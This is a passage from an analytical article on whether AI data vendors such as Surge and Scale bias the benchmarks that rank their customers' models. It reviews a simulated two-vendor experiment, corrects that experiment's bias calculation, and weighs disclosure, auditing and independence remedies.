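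The model also improved by 8.5 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge, two tests that Surge calls external. Meta built AdvancedIF in partnership with Surge, so that test is only partly external. MultiChallenge comes from Scale, a competitor, so the gain there is good evidence that the model became better at following instructions. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and Chen, 2026) reports similar transfer from training in a simulated workplace, with gains of 4.5 to 7.4 points on three tests that the model had not trained on.

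Still, the gain was largest on Surge's own kind of task, at 15.5 points. The comparison is rough, because that figure counts criteria and the others count whole tasks. If it holds, a developer that bought such data would rise further in Surge's ranking than in anyone else's, without either side cheating. On the Tuesday Work Index, which combines several of Surge's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 59.7 in August 2026 and Qwen 3.8 Max scored 58.7. If ComplexConstraints made up a tenth of the index (an invented share), a 15.5-point gain on it would add 1.55 points to Qwen's total, enough to put it ahead of DeepSeek. A model of that size would probably gain less than a small one.

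The same experts may write or mark both the training data and the test. Suppose a cardiologist writes hundreds of model answers for a developer, always starting with the change in medication. If she later writes the rubric for a vendor's test, she may give points for putting that change first, which the developer's model will already have learned to do. Mercor's advertisement for generalists offers both kinds of work in a single job.

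Tests with short exact answers are less exposed to this. Scale's contractors could influence which questions got into Humanity's Last Exam, but their taste in prose hardly affects scores, because marking only means checking a response against the answer key.

### An experiment with two simulated vendors

Bansal and Maini tried to measure the effect of sharing experts between training and testing. They used language models in place of people:

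1. GPT-4o played the experts of one vendor, Alpha, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played those of another, Beta. The two had almost the same rating from users of Chatbot Arena.
2. Both answered the same 10,000 instructions.
3. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a Mistral model on Alpha's answers (model A) and another copy on Beta's (model B).
4. Both copies answered 805 new prompts.
5. GPT-4o and Claude each judged which of the two answers to each prompt was better.

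| Judge | Preferred model A | Preferred model B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha (GPT-4o) | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Beta (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Each row adds up to 803, and the paper does not explain the two missing prompts.

Bansal and Maini also converted the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Model A was 7 points ahead by Alpha's votes but 81 points behind by Beta's. They note that people in the industry treat leads of 5 to 20 points as important.

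To measure each judge's bias, they took the votes it gave to the model trained on its own answers, subtracted the other judge's votes for that model, and divided by the total:

- GPT-4o: (407 − 314) / (407 + 314) = 93 / 721 = 12.9%;
- Claude: (489 − 396) / (489 + 396) = 93 / 885 = 10.5%.

They suggest that the percentages differ because the two judges may evaluate differently, but both percentages come from the same 93 votes. Each judge cast 803 votes, so if Alpha gave model A 93 more than Beta did, Beta must have given model B 93 more. The percentages differ only because model B received more votes overall, which makes its denominator larger. The experiment contains one measurement of bias, a disagreement of 93 votes in 803, or 11.6 percentage points.

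The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 2.5 points, but the votes do not show which judge was biased. Only Beta was biased if impartial readers would have split almost evenly, as Alpha did, and only Alpha was biased if they would have preferred model B 61% of the time, as Beta did. Settling this would have required a third judge with no connection to either model.

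It is also uncertain how well the result applies to human experts, because earlier research cited by Bansal and Maini found that language models recognise their own writing and rate it higher. A vendor employs many people, whose tastes partly cancel out, although a shared style guide could give them common habits. Real developers also mix data from several sources, whereas each Mistral copy learned from a single "vendor". These differences suggest a smaller bias in practice. However, the experiment assumed that both vendors acted in good faith and shared nothing about the test with their customers. A careless vendor could cause a larger bias.

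Bansal and Maini say in a caption that they do not see the effect in Scale's actual rankings, but they give no analysis. Maini also had a connection to the market through an affiliation with DatologyAI, which prepares training data for AI developers.

### Is there direct evidence of favouritism?

No published study appears to have tested whether AI companies do better on their supplier's tests than on independent ones, so there is no direct evidence on whether vendors' rankings favour their customers.

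Individual results are easy to over-interpret. In November 2026 Surge put Google's Gemini 4 Neon first on its index, ahead of Claude. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, put it third on a different index, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Google is a Surge customer, but so are OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two indexes measure different mixes of skills.

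A result for Meta fits the idea of a customer advantage somewhat better. Surge helped Meta build AdvancedIF and reported that training with its rubrics improved instruction following by 13%. In September 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 led ComplexConstraints, Surge's own test of instruction following, while Claude Fable 5.1 led the index as a whole. The obvious innocent explanation is that the training made Meta's model better at following instructions. Scores on a similar test from an unconnected organisation would help to show whether that or a customer advantage explains the result.

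A proper study would compare a customer with a non-customer on both kinds of test:

customer advantage = lead on the vendor's test − lead on independent tests.

As with FrontierMath's held-out problems, the subtraction works only if the tests are equally hard and cover the same skills. Researchers also cannot easily find a leading developer that buys nothing from Surge, and the contracts are secret.

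Researchers could get around this problem by studying Meta's purchase of its stake in Scale, because several large customers cut their spending with Scale at about the same time. They could check whether the scores of those companies' later models fell on Scale's tests relative to tests from other organisations. They would have to allow for the months between buying data and releasing a model, and for any work Scale continued to do for those companies. They would also need tests that changed little over the period, which rules out many.

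### What Surge discloses about a test

Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, published in October 2026, introduces a test of tax work. Each of its 50 assignments includes a client's request and a set of files, such as old tax returns, payroll records and letters from the tax authority. The median assignment has 30 files. In one assignment, a woman asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date keeps a valuable tax break, but she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned that deadline in all five attempts, while OpenAI's Astra never mentioned it.

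Surge explains a good deal about the test. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the expert's criteria. Each task goes through three layers of expert review to check that it is correct, complete and solvable. Surge describes some of the experts' careers, including that of a tax attorney who worked at PwC, Deloitte and Exxon. It also links to the data so that outsiders can examine the tasks.

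A menu above the post advertises Surge's training services and ready-made data, so Surge does not hide that it also sells to AI companies. But the post leaves out which of the companies ranked by the test are customers, whether any of them has bought tax assignments like these, and whether the experts also write training data for them.

Three Claude models scored highest, at 10.8%, 9.6% and 9.2%. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a long-standing customer of Surge. As recently as September 2026, Surge recruited researchers for Anthropic and reviewed their work. That alone is weak grounds for suspicion, since OpenAI is a customer too. If Surge ran each model five times on every assignment, the three models passed 27, 24 and 23 times out of 250, so their order means little.

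Small projects sometimes disclose much more. Epstein says that nobody funded his test of Australian clinical rules and that his only financial tie to the model makers is paying for access. He adds that his consultancy could profit from the attention if it offered advice on clinical AI. He also says that he would continue the project if the models failed, and that raising the pass mark made failure more likely.

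### Which remedies would help?

Bansal and Maini propose that test makers publish a "Financial Incentive Statement". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also calls for clearer disclosure of funding and institutional ties. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use rankings, calls undisclosed conflicts of interest an accountability problem. It notes that people outside the field rely on rankings to choose models and may be unable to judge the methods behind them.

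A bare list of customers would add little in Surge's case, because nearly every leading developer would be on it. A useful statement would say, for each company ranked:

- roughly what share of the vendor's revenue it provides;
- whether it has bought data in the subject of the test, and when;
- whether the people who wrote or marked the test also worked on that data.

Customers may object to this disclosure, since it would tell competitors what they are training. The vendor could give ranges and subject areas without describing the data. Disclosure can also cover individuals. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on their openness, discloses its individual authors' ties to those companies and uses a deliberately broad definition of a conflict of interest.

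A vendor could address a different part of the problem by separating its teams, barring test writers from customer projects and sales staff from the test files. Banks use similar barriers to keep confidential information from passing between divisions. Separation would reduce leaks and shared habits, but both teams would still have the same owner, who knows which customers pay most. It would also be expensive if good experts are as scarce as the vendors say. A vendor with only a dozen suitable specialists in a field may not have enough for two teams.

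An outside auditor could check whether the barriers work, most usefully by comparing the test with the data the vendor has sold and looking for near-copies. No reader can make that comparison. The auditor could also repeat Bansal and Maini's experiment with people, by asking the vendor's experts and unconnected ones to judge the same kinds of responses. Detecting a difference as large as 11.6 points would take about 290 judgements from each group, which would cost about $17,400 at 20 minutes each and $90 an hour. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,570 from each group and cost about $94,000, still a small sum for a company with a billion dollars in revenue.

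A strict independence standard would go further and forbid anyone who sells training data from ranking the buyers' models. American law already bars accounting firms from keeping the books of listed companies they audit, and Bansal and Maini favour a similar separation in AI. Of these remedies, only this one would remove the incentive, but it would also stop Scale, Surge and Mercor from publishing rankings of most leading models. Those companies have the experts and pay for the tests partly as advertising. Someone else would have to fund the tests, and nonprofits such as Epoch AI also have AI companies as clients.

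A milder standard could let vendors write the tests but require an independent organisation to run the models and choose the scoring rule beforehand. Artificial Analysis already does part of this by running Surge's GDP.pdf itself. In its runs, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at one effort setting and 28.0% at a higher one, so someone who could choose the setting afterwards could move the score by about five points. Having an independent organisation run the test keeps the vendor from making that choice, but it doesn't prevent bias in the questions.

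Readers can already compare a model's rank on tests from several makers, but the comparison works only if the tests are separate. In October 2026, six of Surge's tests became part of another company's index, the Fireworks Specialized Intelligence Index. A model that does well on Surge's tests will tend to do well on that index too, and readers may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

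The way an index combines its tests also affects how far an advantage on a few of them can raise a model's rank. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many parts of a combined test a developer would have to train on to reach first place. On one collection of 24 tasks, the median for 4,507 models was 13 tasks if the ranking used average scores and 22 if it used the mean win rate, which is how often a model beats each of the others. A very large gain on a few tasks can raise an average a lot, but once a model beats every other model on a task, a higher score on that task doesn't improve its win rate. The same should hold for an advantage that comes from a vendor's data. Models already near the top need far fewer tasks than the median, though, and those are the models whose order people argue about.
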